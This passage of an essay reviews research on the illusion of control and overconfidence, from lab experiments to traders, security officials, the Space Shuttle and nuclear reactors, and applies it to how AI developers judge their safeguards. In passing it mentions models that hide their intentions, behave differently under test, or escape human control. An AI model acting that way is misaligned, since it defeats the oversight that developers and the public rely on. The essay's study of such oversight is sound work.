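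Strictly, an observer has an illusion of causality, because she overrates the drug's influence rather than her own, but the same learning process could produce both errors. Yon, Bunce and Press (2020), in *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, reached a compatible conclusion with a different method. Their 48 participants rotated a hidden hand while a dot circled on a screen, either following the hand or replaying an earlier movement. People claimed control on 88% of the trials where they had it and on 36% of those where they did not. False claims were more likely when the replayed movement happened to resemble the hand's. A model in which people responded only to this resemblance predicted the errors about as well as one that added a general tendency to claim control.

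Given these findings, a study of AI labs could miss the illusion if it compared a safeguard's builders with colleagues who saw the same results. If a lopsided record misleads everyone who sees it, both groups will overrate the safeguard equally. A better test would give outsiders with no stake in the company two records that differ only in how often the safeguard was on. The yoked experiments also suggest that an independent review board may make the same mistake as the engineers if it reads the same incident log.

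### Preventing a bad outcome

Most of these experiments involve producing something good, such as a recovery, whereas a safeguard is meant to prevent something bad. Blanco and Matute compared the two goals in *Exploring the Factors That Encourage the Illusions of Control* (2015). On each of 50 trials, students at the University of Leuven chose whether to press a button, and then a light came on or stayed off regardless of their choice. Some students had to make the light come on and others had to prevent it. They then rated their influence from −100 (pressing always prevented the light) to +100 (pressing always caused it), so they could err in either direction.

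| Goal | How often the light came on | Average rating (correct answer: 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Make the light come on | 80% | +25 |
| Make the light come on | 20% | −1 |
| Prevent the light | 80% | +10 |
| Prevent the light | 20% | −34 |

Only the +25 and the −34 differed reliably from zero. Students overrated their influence when they mostly got the outcome they wanted, which for prevention means that the bad outcome was rare. In both groups, students who pressed more had stronger illusions. But 30 of the 77 students did not make this error and gave a rating of exactly zero.

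Blanco and Matute excluded two other students, who pressed the button on every trial. These students never saw what the light did when they didn't press, so they couldn't tell from experience whether the button worked. AI companies often keep a deployed safeguard on all the time in the same way, usually for good reason, since they don't want to remove a protection just to see what happens.

People can develop an illusion of prevention, believing that they are preventing a bad outcome, even when that outcome never occurs. Blanco and Matute cite a 2003 experiment by Aeschleman and colleagues that found this. The worst events that AI safeguards are supposed to prevent, such as a model permanently escaping human control, have not occurred either.

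### Early wins

The order of successes might matter as well as the total. In Langer and Roth's rigged coin-flip experiment, early winners rated their ability higher than other participants did. In *Outcome sequences and illusion of control*, Eben, Chen and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment online with 289 people, using the original sequences. Early winners got seven of the first ten flips right, five of the next ten and three of the last ten, while late winners had the reverse.

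Early winners remembered about 1.5 more correct guesses than late winners did. They also expected to get nearly six more right in the next 100 flips and rated their skill at prediction six points higher on a 100-point scale. Only the difference in memory passed the strict significance test the team had chosen beforehand, and no comparison between early and late winners reached the team's threshold for decisive evidence. Early winners were no more likely than late winners to think practice would help.

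Ejova, Navarro and Delfabbro (2013), in *Success-slope effects on the illusion of control and on remembered success-frequency*, objected that Langer and Roth had reached their conclusion without directly asking participants about control. Someone who remembers more correct guesses than she made may have a faulty memory without believing that she influenced the outcome. In their own experiment, 334 people played a soccer-themed gambling game, and everyone won 8 of 48 rounds. People credited their own skill and strategy most when the wins became more frequent over time, which is the opposite of Langer and Roth's result. One explanation is that late wins make people feel they are learning the game.

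Ejova and colleagues reviewed five earlier experiments. Four found a stronger illusion of control when wins came early, and one found a stronger illusion when wins came late. *Examining the Illusion of Control via Outcome Sequences* reports mixed results from two later studies with an online slot machine. Early winners reported more control than late winners in the first study, but total scores did not differ in the second, where the prizes varied in size.

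Early success therefore produces overconfidence less reliably than frequent success does. A filter that fails badly at first and then improves might make its builders as overconfident as one that starts well, because they would credit their repairs for each good week. They would often be right, since repairs do improve filters, whereas these games contained nothing to learn.

### A safeguard that is almost always on

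In an invented example, a company keeps records on 20 products for 50 weeks each, or 1,000 weeks in all. A safeguard meant to prevent harmful incidents is on in 900 of those weeks and off in the other 100.

| | No incident | Incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard on | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Safeguard off | 95 | 5 | 100 |

With the safeguard on, 855 of 900 weeks (95%) pass without an incident. With it off, 95 of 100 (95%) do. ΔP is zero, so the record provides no evidence that the safeguard works, even though it contains 855 weeks in which the safeguard was on and nothing went wrong. Both densities are high, the combination that produces the strongest illusions in the laboratory.

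A ΔP of zero in this record does not justify strong confidence that the safeguard works or that it is useless. The record has only 100 weeks with the safeguard off, so the 95% confidence interval for ΔP runs from about −4.5 to +4.5 percentage points. The safeguard could be cutting the share of bad weeks almost in half, from 9.5% to 5%. The company might also have switched it off only in quiet weeks, when few people were using the product, which would hide a real benefit.

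Now suppose that the safeguard was on in all 1,000 weeks, and 950 passed without incident. The first term of the formula is 950/1,000, but the second is 0/0, which is undefined, so ΔP cannot be computed. Without the safeguard there might have been 950 good weeks or 300, and we could not find out how many from another ten years of records with the safeguard always on.

Matute and colleagues used the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a simple model of learning, to simulate how the illusion might develop. Under this rule, the causes present on a trial share credit for the outcome, and after the trial each gains or loses credit in proportion to the gap between what happened and what the learner expected. The background, meaning everything else about the situation, is always one of these causes. In the simulation, when ΔP is zero, a useless action gains credit at first, then loses it to the background because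 the outcome keeps occurring on trials without the action. The action takes longest to lose credit when both it and the outcome are common. In human experiments, the illusion was still there after 100 trials.

This correction never happens if the action is always present. In the simulation, the action gained strength three times as fast as the background (rates of 0.3 and 0.1). When both are present every time, they split each adjustment three to one, so a useless safeguard would end up with three quarters of the credit for the good weeks and would not lose it. The exact share depends on the chosen rates, and engineers can reason in ways that this rule doesn't capture, but it shows why a longer record doesn't necessarily correct the error.

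Crediting a useless safeguard can also keep people from recognizing one that works. In *The dark side of cognitive illusions*, Yarritu, Matute and Luque (2015) first showed 147 students a series of patients, some of whom took a useless medicine. One group of students saw 80% of patients take it, and the other saw 20%. Patients recovered equally often with and without it. In the next phase, every treated patient took the useless medicine together with a new one that worked, which raised recovery from 70% to 90%. Students who had developed the stronger illusion about the old medicine had more trouble learning that the new one was effective. Similarly, a lab that adds a good monitor to a useless filter could credit the filter and later keep it instead of the monitor.

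### How well this fits AI development

This mechanism fits AI work better than ticket choice does, because it arises in the ordinary conditions of a well-run service, where protections stay on and most weeks are uneventful. It doesn't require anyone to feel lucky or to think that picking a safeguard makes the safeguard work better. The evidence is also better, because researchers know the true contingency and have reproduced both density effects many times.

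This evidence comes from students and volunteers, most of whom spent less than an hour on an unfamiliar task. As *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control* explains, there is little evidence from everyday life because researchers almost never know how much control people really have outside the laboratory.

AI labs are partly an exception, because they can measure what happens without a safeguard. A team can run the same 10,000 attacks against a model with its filter on and with it off, which fills all four cells in an afternoon. Matute's participants judged their control well when they were told to test it, and the team is in the same position. The advantage is smaller for a safeguard against a model that hides its intentions, because the model may behave differently in a test than in use. It is smallest for rare disasters, because a lab could run thousands of trials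 with the safeguard off and see none.

Developers also have information that the students lacked. The students had only the pattern of recoveries, whereas an engineer may know exactly how a firewall blocks a connection and would be right to trust it before seeing any results. Developers know much less about how training meant to make a model honest works, because nobody can yet identify everything the training changed by examining the model. Many safeguards also keep logs of what they stop. A log of 400 blocked requests is evidence that the filter does something, but it does not give the number of incidents prevented, because some of those requests would have caused no harm and the model would have refused others anyway.

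## Statistical explanations and when they predict underestimation

In most experiments, people had no control at all, so they could only err by overestimating it. Some researchers suspect that people have a general difficulty with noisy evidence, which these experiments have made look like a tendency to overestimate control. If they are right, people who have a lot of control should underestimate it, and AI developers should be too pessimistic about some of their safeguards.

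### People who have real control

Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, had participants try to change the color of a screen by clicking a mouse, which worked 0%, 15%, 85% or 100% of the time. Collins (2016), in *The illusion of the illusion of control*, reports that people overestimated their control at 0% and 15%, underestimated it at 85%, and judged it accurately at 100%. Gino and colleagues concluded that people estimate their control imperfectly, and that earlier researchers had found mostly overestimates because they had studied situations with little control.

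Francesca Gino handled all the data files for this paper, and her co-author Don Moore never had the raw data. Moore disclosed this on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators record the sources of the data in their joint papers. This matters because other researchers have accused Gino of falsifying data in several other papers, which she denies. Moore has since repeated the second of the paper's three studies, using a preregistered plan, and reports that the results largely match the original. According to Many Co-Authors, a replication of a different paper by Gino and Moore, on how people use advice, failed. The claim that people underrate high control should therefore rest on Moore's replication rather than the original studies.

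The prediction that people underestimate their control when it is high also has some older support. Moore and Healy cite two experiments that found this, Jenkins and Ward's from 1965 and Alloy and Abramson's from 1979, which used a button and a light. Both are better known for finding that people overestimate their control.

### Estimates as a weighted average

A simple model of these errors treats a person's estimate as a mixture of evidence and expectation:

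estimate = w × true control + (1 − w) × prior

The prior is what the person would guess before seeing any evidence, and w is the weight of the evidence, from 0 to 1. Suppose the prior is 50% and w is 0.6. Someone with no control then estimates their control at 0.6 × 0% + 0.4 × 50% = 20%.

| True control | Model's estimate | Participants' judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | Too high |
| 15% | 29% | Too high |
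| 85% | 71% | Too low |
| 100% | 80% | Accurate |

The model fits the direction of the errors at the first three levels of control but not at 100%. Perhaps the evidence is clearer at 100% because a person whose every click works has no failures to explain, which would push w toward 1. With no control, the evidence could still be ambiguous if the screen sometimes changes by itself, because a change can then follow a useless click by coincidence.

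Moore and Healy derived a formula of this kind from Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Their example is a student guessing her score on a quiz she has just taken. If the quiz seems to have gone surprisingly well, part of that impression is probably wrong (there may have been trick questions), so she discounts it. When both the prior and the errors in the evidence follow bell curves, the right weight is

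w = variance of the prior / (variance of the prior + variance of the errors)

If levels of control typically vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 30 points, and a person's impression of her own control has an error of about 24.5 points, then w, the weight on her impression, is 900/(900 + 600) = 0.6, and she guesses 20% when she has no control. If better evidence cuts the error to 10 points, w rises to 0.9 and her guess falls to 5%.

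This pattern can appear even if nobody does the calculation. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* explains that it follows whenever people's estimates track the truth imperfectly, because someone who has done extremely well has more room to guess too low than too high. Klusowski and colleagues also mention imperfect estimates as one alternative explanation for results that look like an illusion of control caused by choice.

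If the prior is right on average, these errors do not make people optimistic overall, because the overestimates at the low end cancel the underestimates at the high end. People are optimistic overall only if their prior is too high. Suppose a company's safeguards are 30% effective on average and its engineers initially expect 50%. With w at 0.6, their average estimate is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 50 = 38%, which is eight points too high.

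The simple model also leaves much of the evidence from repeated trials unexplained. In Studer's experiment, the group that saw the bulb light more often gave much higher ratings. Neither group had any control, so with the same prior and unbiased evidence they should have given the same rating. Frequent success must have raised people's expectations or distorted how they read the evidence. The formula also can't give a person with no control an estimate above her prior, so it fits the comparison group's average rating of 57 for a useless medicine only if people expected the medicine to be more than 57% effective before they saw any patients.

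### Why people might expect control

In 2012 the psychologists Adam Harris and Magda Osman argued that it can be rational to expect control where there is none. In daily life, people who can choose, practice and try harder usually do have some influence on what happens, so these skill cues are evidence of control. Suppose that half of the situations a person meets are controllable, and that skill cues appear in 80% of those and 20% of the others. When she sees skill cues, the probability that she has control is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. A lottery that lets her pick her own numbers offers a skill cue but no control, so she will overestimate her control over the result even though her inference is reasonable.

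Experience could mislead an engineer in the same way. In ordinary software, correcting the faulty line usually fixes the fault. Retraining a model is less dependable, because the model may behave well on cases like those in its training and badly on others. Engineers who expect retraining to be as reliable as correcting code will start with too high a prior that it worked, even if they then update correctly on the evidence.

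Harris and Osman also argue that in many situations, people lose more by underestimating their chance of having control than by overestimating it. Pressing a dead elevator button wastes a second, while never pressing a working one means a long wait. But this is a reason to press the button even for someone who thinks it has only a 10% chance of working, so it doesn't require believing that the button works.

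Czupryna, Kubińska and Markiewicz (2018), in *Can Conjugate Prior Probability Explain the Illusion of Control?*, tried to separate reasonable expectations from faulty reasoning. Their results suggest that some of the illusion came from people's prior assumptions about how much control they had, and some came from emotional engagement, which biased how they updated their beliefs.

People may also mistake a coincidence for control, as in Yon and colleagues' experiment with the hidden hand and the circling dot. Their model of a person who responds only to chance resemblances accounted for 66.5% of the variation in how strongly participants leaned toward claiming control. Adding a general tendency to claim control raised the figure only to 66.9%.

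This is good evidence that coincidences can produce an illusion of control in people who have no inflated view of themselves. It is less clear that they produce all of it. In a simpler simulation by the same team, the bias toward claiming control was only about a third as strong as in the real participants. Participants also knew that they would have real control on half the trials, which is a high prior. As Yon and colleagues acknowledge, coincidences within a task cannot explain the behavior of Langer's card players, who bet before seeing any outcome.

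Coincidences are common in short tests. Suppose that 20% of attacks on a model succeed, and an engineer adds a patch that does nothing. She runs 10 attacks before the patch and 10 after it. There is a 39% chance that fewer attacks succeed the second time, and even a drop of one success, the smallest possible, looks like an improvement of ten percentage points. If she ran 1,000 attacks each time, luck would almost never produce a ten-point drop.

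### Biases that reduce the cost of errors

Harris and Osman's argument about costs explains why people might act as if they had control. *On the Cost of Misperception* (Gossner and Steiner, 2018) shows mathematically why a false belief might also help. In its model, a person works out a probability correctly, stores a number for it in memory, and later recalls that number with a random error. She then takes whichever action looks best. She can't avoid the error, but she can store a number slightly higher or lower than the true probability.

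A wrong probability does harm only if it changes what she does. The cost of an error therefore depends on where she is close to indifferent between two actions, since a small error there can tip the choice. If the true probability is p and she recalls q, her expected loss is

L(p, q) = ∫ₚ^q v″(s)(s − p) ds

Here v(s) is the payoff she can expect if the probability is s and she knows it. Its second derivative, v″(s), is large where a small change in belief often switches her choice and the switch matters a lot. If v″ is larger below p than above it, recalling a number that is too low reduces her expected payoff more than recalling one that is too high by the same amount, so she does best to store a number above p.

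Suppose p is 50% and her memory is off by ten points, up or down with equal chance. If v″ is 1.5 times as large at 42% as at 62%, the best number to store is 52%. She will then recall either 42%, an error of 8 points with a weight of 1.5, or 62%, an error of 12 points with a weight of 1, so the weighted error is 12 either way.

To derive an illusion of control from this, Gossner and Steiner let p be the probability that the person's choices have large effects. When they do, one option is usually much better than the others, so she is seldom close to indifferent. Overrating her influence then changes her decisions less often than underrating it does, so her best strategy is to overrate it. This result depends on the kinds of decision she faces. If v″ rises with p, she does best to underrate her influence, and if v″ is constant, she does best with no bias. The proof shows that a bias could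 be useful, but experiments are needed to establish whether people have it.

A decision about releasing an AI model could reverse the direction of the useful bias. Suppose a company will release a model only if it is at least 95% sure the safeguards are good enough, and the evidence justifies 90%. Remembering the figure as 85% changes nothing, since the staff hold the model back either way, but remembering it as 96% leads them to release a model they should have held back. A company in this position does best to remember its safeguards as somewhat worse than they are. When the evidence justifies 98%, the more useful error under the same formula is in the other direction, because remembering 94% would stop a release that meets the company's standard.

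### Picking the option that looks best

Even a team whose estimates are unbiased can end up too optimistic. Suppose it compares five safeguards, each of which really blocks 90% of attacks. It tests each one on 100 attacks, which gives every score a standard error of 3 percentage points. Some scores come out too high and others too low, and the average is right. But the team picks the highest score, and the highest of five such scores is on average about 1.16 standard errors above the truth:

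90 + 1.16 × 3 ≈ 93.5%

The team now believes that 6.5% of attacks get through, when the real figure is 10%. If the team tests the winner on 100 new attacks, it will block 90 of them on average. The gap grows with the number of candidates, so the best of ten equally good safeguards would appear to block 94.6% of attacks. More testing shrinks the gap. With 900 attacks on each of the five, the winner would appear to block 91.2%. The gap also shrinks if one safeguard is much better than the others, because luck then has less effect on which one wins.

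Tong, Feiler and Ivantsova (2018), in *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, tested whether people allow for this effect. In four studies, students and managers mostly did not. One experiment used listing sheets from recent home sales. According to the Tuck School of Business' *Curb Your Enthusiasm*, participants looked at six houses, picked the one they thought had sold for the most, and estimated its price. They overestimated it significantly compared with people who judged a single house assigned at random.

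In other experiments, people estimated the scores of job candidates and the money in jars. The Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science* reports that their estimates were generally unbiased when they judged the options one at a time, but that they overestimated the best option in a set. The overestimate was greater when the true values were close together or the set was larger.

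In a follow-up with houses, people overestimated the house they would eventually choose even before choosing it. They had no decision to justify yet, so motivated reasoning after the fact can't explain the result. The result is also consistent with Klusowski and colleagues' finding that the act of choosing adds no confidence.

These results are in some tension with the weighted-average model, in which people discount noisy evidence. A team that discounted its scores correctly would not be overoptimistic about the winner. Suppose the candidates' true blocking rates vary around 90% with a standard deviation of 3 points, the same as the error in the scores. Then w is 9/(9 + 9) = 0.5, and the best estimate for a safeguard that scores 94% is 92%. Tong and colleagues found that people don't correct this much. The two sets of results are compatible if people discount noisy evidence somewhat, but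 less than they should when comparing options.

Selection can also make people too pessimistic. If a lab runs five noisy tests of how often a model helps with a dangerous task and reports only the worst result, it will tend to overstate the danger. If the true rate is 10% and the error is again 3 points, the worst of five results would average about 13.5%. A cautious lab might deliberately report only the worst result.

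Deciding can create overconfidence without any lucky scores. Boyle, Russo and Kim (2025), in *When deciding creates overconfidence*, asked entrepreneurs to accept or reject a hypothetical business, such as one that made a laundry additive. After an introduction, the entrepreneurs read four pieces of information that the researchers had written and pretested to favor neither answer. They tended to read each piece as support for the option they already preferred, which made them more confident and so more likely to misread the next one. This happened whether they leaned toward accepting or rejecting the business. A team deciding whether to release a model might likewise read mixed test results as reassuring or alarming, depending on which way it already leans.

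### Predictions for developers

Each of the statistical explanations allows for errors in both directions, under different conditions.

| Source of error | Developers should be too optimistic when | Developers should be too pessimistic when |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy evidence and a middling prior | A safeguard does very little | A safeguard almost always works |
| Expectations from past work | They have less control than they used to | They have more control than they used to |
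| Coincidences in small samples | Results improve by luck after a useless change | Bad luck hides the benefit of a useful change |
| Unequal costs of error | Underrating control would spoil more decisions | Overrating control would spoil more decisions |
| Selection | They pick the safeguard with the best score | They report the worst of several danger tests |

Noisy evidence would lead a company to spread its trust too evenly across its safeguards. Suppose that a network block stops 99% of a model's attempts to reach the internet, and that training the model to be honest prevents only 10% of its lies. With a prior of 50% and w at 0.6, engineers would rate these measures at about 79% and 26%. They would still know which one works better, but they would rely on the block too little and on the training too much. Underrating a strong safeguard is a form of caution that can do harm, because a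 team may replace the safeguard as a result.

Past experience matters especially in AI because each generation of models can differ so much from the last. Suppose a company's safeguards stopped 90% of harmful actions by its previous model, and its engineers take this as their prior for the next one. If the new model is harder to control and the safeguards now stop only 40%, the engineers will estimate 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 90 = 60%, 20 points too high. If the safeguards had instead improved from 40% to 90%, the engineers would estimate 70%, 20 points too low. On this account, developers overestimate their safeguards when models become harder to control faster than safeguards improve, and underestimate them when safeguards improve faster.

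Collins doubts that overrating control is the worse mistake. He argues that people influence many outcomes in everyday life, and that it may be better to err on the side of believing they can get things done. That seems right for someone deciding whether to apply for a job, where a failed attempt does little harm. It is much less convincing for a company deciding whether it can contain a model, because most of the harm from a mistake could fall on other people.

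Researchers could distinguish these statistical errors from general optimism by asking developers to predict the measured performance of many safeguards, from some that hardly work to some that almost never fail. If developers are generally optimistic, their predictions should be too high across most of that range. If their errors come only from noisy evidence, their predictions should be too high for the weak safeguards and too low for the strong ones. The study would need to include strong safeguards, because both explanations predict overestimates for weak ones.

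## Evidence from other professions and hazardous technologies

Most of the experiments described so far tested students and online volunteers, so arguing that AI developers overrate their control also requires evidence that experts make this error. The closest evidence comes from people who judge uncertain outcomes for a living, and from engineers and managers who estimated the risks of machines that later failed.

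### Traders at a keyboard

Fenton-O'Creevy, Nicholson and colleagues (2003), in *Trading on illusions*, tested 107 people at four investment banks. David Foulke of the investment firm Alpha Architect reports that the banks were in London and the group consisted of 52 traders, 40 managers of traders and 15 senior managers. The Bloomberg columnist Mark Gilbert describes the task. A line on a screen started at zero and moved up or down every half-second for 50 seconds. The researchers told the traders that pressing Z, X or C might affect the line, then asked how much they thought they had influenced it. In fact, the keys did nothing. Some traders realized that the line followed a preset course, while others believed they had full control.

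Traders with a stronger illusion of control earned less and got lower performance ratings from their managers. According to Gilbert, the illusion was associated with lower pay and desk profits but had no clear link to risk management, analytical ability or people skills. Few other results connect a laboratory measure of the illusion with job performance.

Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues concluded that the illusion is harmful, at least in trading. A trader who thinks he can steer a random line may also mistake lucky trades for skillful ones and repeat them. But a correlation can't show that the illusion caused the poor results, and the poor results might have caused the illusion. *Improved decision-making for traders and private investors in financial markets*, the Open University's summary of this research, attributes illusions of control to people's avoidance of negative emotion, and a trader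 who is losing money has more negative emotion to avoid. Some other trait could also explain both. A person who quickly notices that a chart moves on its own may also be good at recognizing noise in a market, whatever he believes about his own influence.

The correlation also doesn't show whether trading makes people more or less prone to the illusion. To find out, researchers would have to give the same task to people outside finance, or follow traders through their careers. The study does show that some traders still had the illusion after working in a job where they could see their profits and losses every day.

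Traders may trade often for reasons other than confidence in their trades, so the amount of trading at banks does not by itself show an illusion of control. Willman, Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues (2006), in *Noise trading and the management of operational risk*, drew on the same research project to argue that frequent trading can be rational even when it makes no profit. A trade can give a trader information that nobody would share without getting something in return, speed up his learning and maintain his relationships with other traders. An engineer who tries thirty small changes to a model may likewise be experimenting, without believing that each change will help.

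### Experience in currency markets

Oberlechner and Osler (2009), in *Overconfidence in Currency Markets*, compared dealers with different amounts of experience. In 2002 they sent a survey to every North American bank that dealt in foreign exchange, and 416 people replied, from trainees to heads of trading. The dealers forecast five exchange rates for two dates, in December 2002 and June 2003. For each forecast, they gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the actual rate.

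If the dealers had been well calibrated, about 10% of the ranges would have missed, but 39% of the December ranges and 76% of the June ranges did. These figures could exaggerate the problem, because everyone was forecasting the same few exchange rates, and one unusual swing in the dollar could make hundreds of dealers wrong at the same time. Oberlechner and Osler therefore also compared the dealers' ranges with ranges from a statistical model of how much each currency normally moves. The dealers' ranges were on average about half as wide as they should have been, and experience made no detectable difference.

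| Years of trading | How much too narrow the ranges were | How far dealers rated themselves above their boss's rating (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | 46% | 0.50 |
| 9 to 14 | 47% | 0.47 |
| 15 or more | 50% | 0.65 |

The last column measures overplacement. Three quarters of the dealers said they were more successful than the average trader. Dealers who gave narrow ranges were only slightly more likely to overrate their success (a correlation of 0.15), which fits Moore and Healy's distinction between the two errors.

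The survey compared different people at one time, so it can't show how any individual changed. Oberlechner and Osler suggest that confident dealers may win promotion by impressing others. If so, experience could make each dealer a little more realistic while banks kept promoting the most confident ones.

Experts in some other fields judge their own accuracy better. Oberlechner and Osler cite studies in which professional weather forecasters and bridge champions showed no overconfidence. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred forecasts can check whether it rained on 70% of such days. Currency dealers also get daily feedback, but on their profits, and most trade over much shorter periods than the survey asked about. They may never have checked how often their long-range forecasts were wrong.

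AI developers are in the same position as weather forecasters only when they write down a prediction, such as a model's score on next week's test, and soon compare it with the result. Oberlechner and Osler also cite a study closer to software work, which found that information technology experts were almost as overconfident as novices, though both groups wrongly expected the experts to be less overconfident.

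### Two thousand national security officials

The largest of these studies, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The participants, who advise on wars and alliances, were studying at four institutions, including the US National War College and the NATO Defense College. In most classes, more than 90% of students took part, which limits self-selection bias.

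Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. Some officials answered in percentages and others in the verbal terms that US intelligence agencies use.

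| Official's answer | How often the statement was true |
|---|---|
| 90% chance | 57% |
| 10% chance | 32% |
| "Almost certain" | 68% |
| "Remote chance" | 12% |

Even when officials gave a probability of 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. All nineteen groups that took the survey were overconfident, and their forecasts were worse than their judgments about facts.

Friedman scored each official with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one). Lower scores are better. Saying 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the statement is true, and 0.9² = 0.81 if it is false. Since the statements that officials rated at 90% were true 57% of the time, those answers scored an average of

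0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81 = 0.354

An official who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25, where lower is better. The officials averaged 0.280 over the whole survey. They did know something, because the statements they thought likely were true more often than the ones they thought unlikely. But 68% of them were so overconfident that they would have scored better by answering 50% every time, and 96% would have improved by making all their answers less certain.

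Professional experience doesn't seem to have made the officials less overconfident. Friedman gave one group's survey to 775 people recruited online, and they were about as overconfident as the officials.

The officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement they read. Friedman randomly gave them one of two versions of each question. For example, some estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to the two versions should add up to at most 100%, but they added up to 110%, and the sum exceeded 100% for 244 of the 280 questions. A company might therefore get a more reassuring answer if it asks its staff how likely a safeguard is to hold than if it asks how likely it is to fail.

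#### Two minutes of training

Friedman also tested a way to reduce the overconfidence. Before the survey, a random subset of officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident, looking at a chart of those participants' errors, and learning that almost all of them would have scored better with less certainty. These officials had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better).

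This is impressive for two minutes of training, but the improvement was only 6%, and the trained officials still did worse on average than if they had answered 50% to every question. About 91% of the gain came from greater caution, so the training did little to help them tell true statements from false ones. Friedman could test them only once, right after they had read the material, and doesn't know how long the effect lasts.

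A warning to be less certain also helps only people who are overconfident. Friedman cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes of 1,514 forecasts that Canadian intelligence analysts made on the job. Mandel and Barnes found that the analysts were underconfident, so the same warning would probably have made their forecasts worse.

Friedman's officials answered survey questions quickly, and he presents the results as evidence about their intuitions, not their considered decisions. The Canadian forecasts, by contrast, were official products. A lab's written argument that a model is safe, which several people draft and review, is more like the Canadian forecasts, while an engineer's guess in a meeting is more like a survey answer. Friedman notes that other studies of intelligence forecasts have found overconfidence, so careful work does not guarantee good calibration.

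The study is strong evidence that professionals can be overprecise, but it doesn't show that they have an illusion of control, because none of the officials could influence whether the statements were true. People who build a machine do influence its safety, so their estimates of its risks are more like the judgments AI developers make.

### The Space Shuttle

After the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing its crew, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, compared estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew on a given flight. They ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300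 years and expect to lose only one.

NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times before retiring it in 2011 and lost two orbiters, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003. That is about 1 loss in 68 flights. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of at least two losses would have been 39%, so the engineers' figure fits the record well. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, the chance would have been about one in a million. Two losses are too few to distinguish between estimates that are closer together, because they are compatible with a true risk anywhere from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19.

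The engineers had the advantage of hindsight, since Feynman asked them just after a Shuttle had failed. But one estimate didn't depend on anyone's feeling about the Shuttle. NASA's range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring the risk of a single rocket below 1 in 100. The Shuttle used two, so the risk per flight would be higher. NASA officials objected that Ullian's figures came from unmanned rockets, and said that for a manned vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

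#### Who was right about the engines?

Feynman's figures for the Shuttle's main engines suggest that the people closest to a machine, and not only their managers, can misjudge its risks.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of the main engines causing a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
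| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Rocketdyne's engineers, who built the engines, were far more confident in them than NASA's engineers were, and NASA's engineers were more confident than the independent adviser. This suggests that closeness to a technology does not always make people more realistic about its risks.

But Rocketdyne may have been right. The main engines caused neither of the two Shuttle losses. If they had carried a 1 in 100 risk of destroying the Shuttle on each flight, the chance of completing 135 flights without such a loss would still have been 26%. At 2 in 100, it would have been 7%. The record is therefore some evidence against the adviser's higher figure, but it doesn't show whether 1 in 300 or 1 in 10,000 was closer to the true risk. NASA also kept modifying the engines after Feynman wrote, so the later flights don't fully test estimates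 from 1986.

#### How warnings became reassurance

Engineers had seen the faults that worried Feynman. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the solid rocket boosters, though the seals should not have eroded at all. In one case the erosion reached a third of the seal's radius. In a test, a seal had failed only when cut one radius deep, so officials said there was a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge with a beam cracked a third of the way through, whose design has failed even though the bridge is still standing.

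Something similar happened with turbine blades in the engines. NASA originally required two sample engines to each run twice as long as the engine it was certifying. After inspectors found cracked blades at 1,375 seconds of full-power running, NASA set the limit for blades at 1,375 seconds, with no margin. The US aviation regulator counted a crack as a failure, but people began to count only a broken blade, and by that definition no blade had ever failed.

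Like the participants in the repeated-trial experiments, these officials repeatedly saw a good outcome follow their action. Each safe flight made the last decision to launch look better. Feynman wrote that officials "fooled themselves" into thinking they understood the erosion, which comes close to describing an illusion of control. But he also suggested that managers might have been trying to assure the government of success to keep NASA's funding, in which case they may not have believed their own figure.

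NASA did better with the Shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested each release as an adversary would, treated every error as serious and traced its origin. Feynman saw no sign that standards were slipping there. His comparison suggests that organizations can prevent such slippage, although software is easier to test repeatedly than a rocket.

### Nuclear reactors

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study*, an early attempt to calculate the risk of a nuclear accident. A team under the engineer Norman Rasmussen listed the sequences of failures that could melt a reactor's core and estimated how likely each one was. The team put the total probability of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

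A reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted in 1979, one at Chernobyl exploded in 1986, and three at Fukushima Daiichi melted in 2011. By then the world's power reactors had run for a combined total of roughly 14,500 years. Rasmussen's rate implies 0.7 melted cores over that time, compared with the five that occurred.

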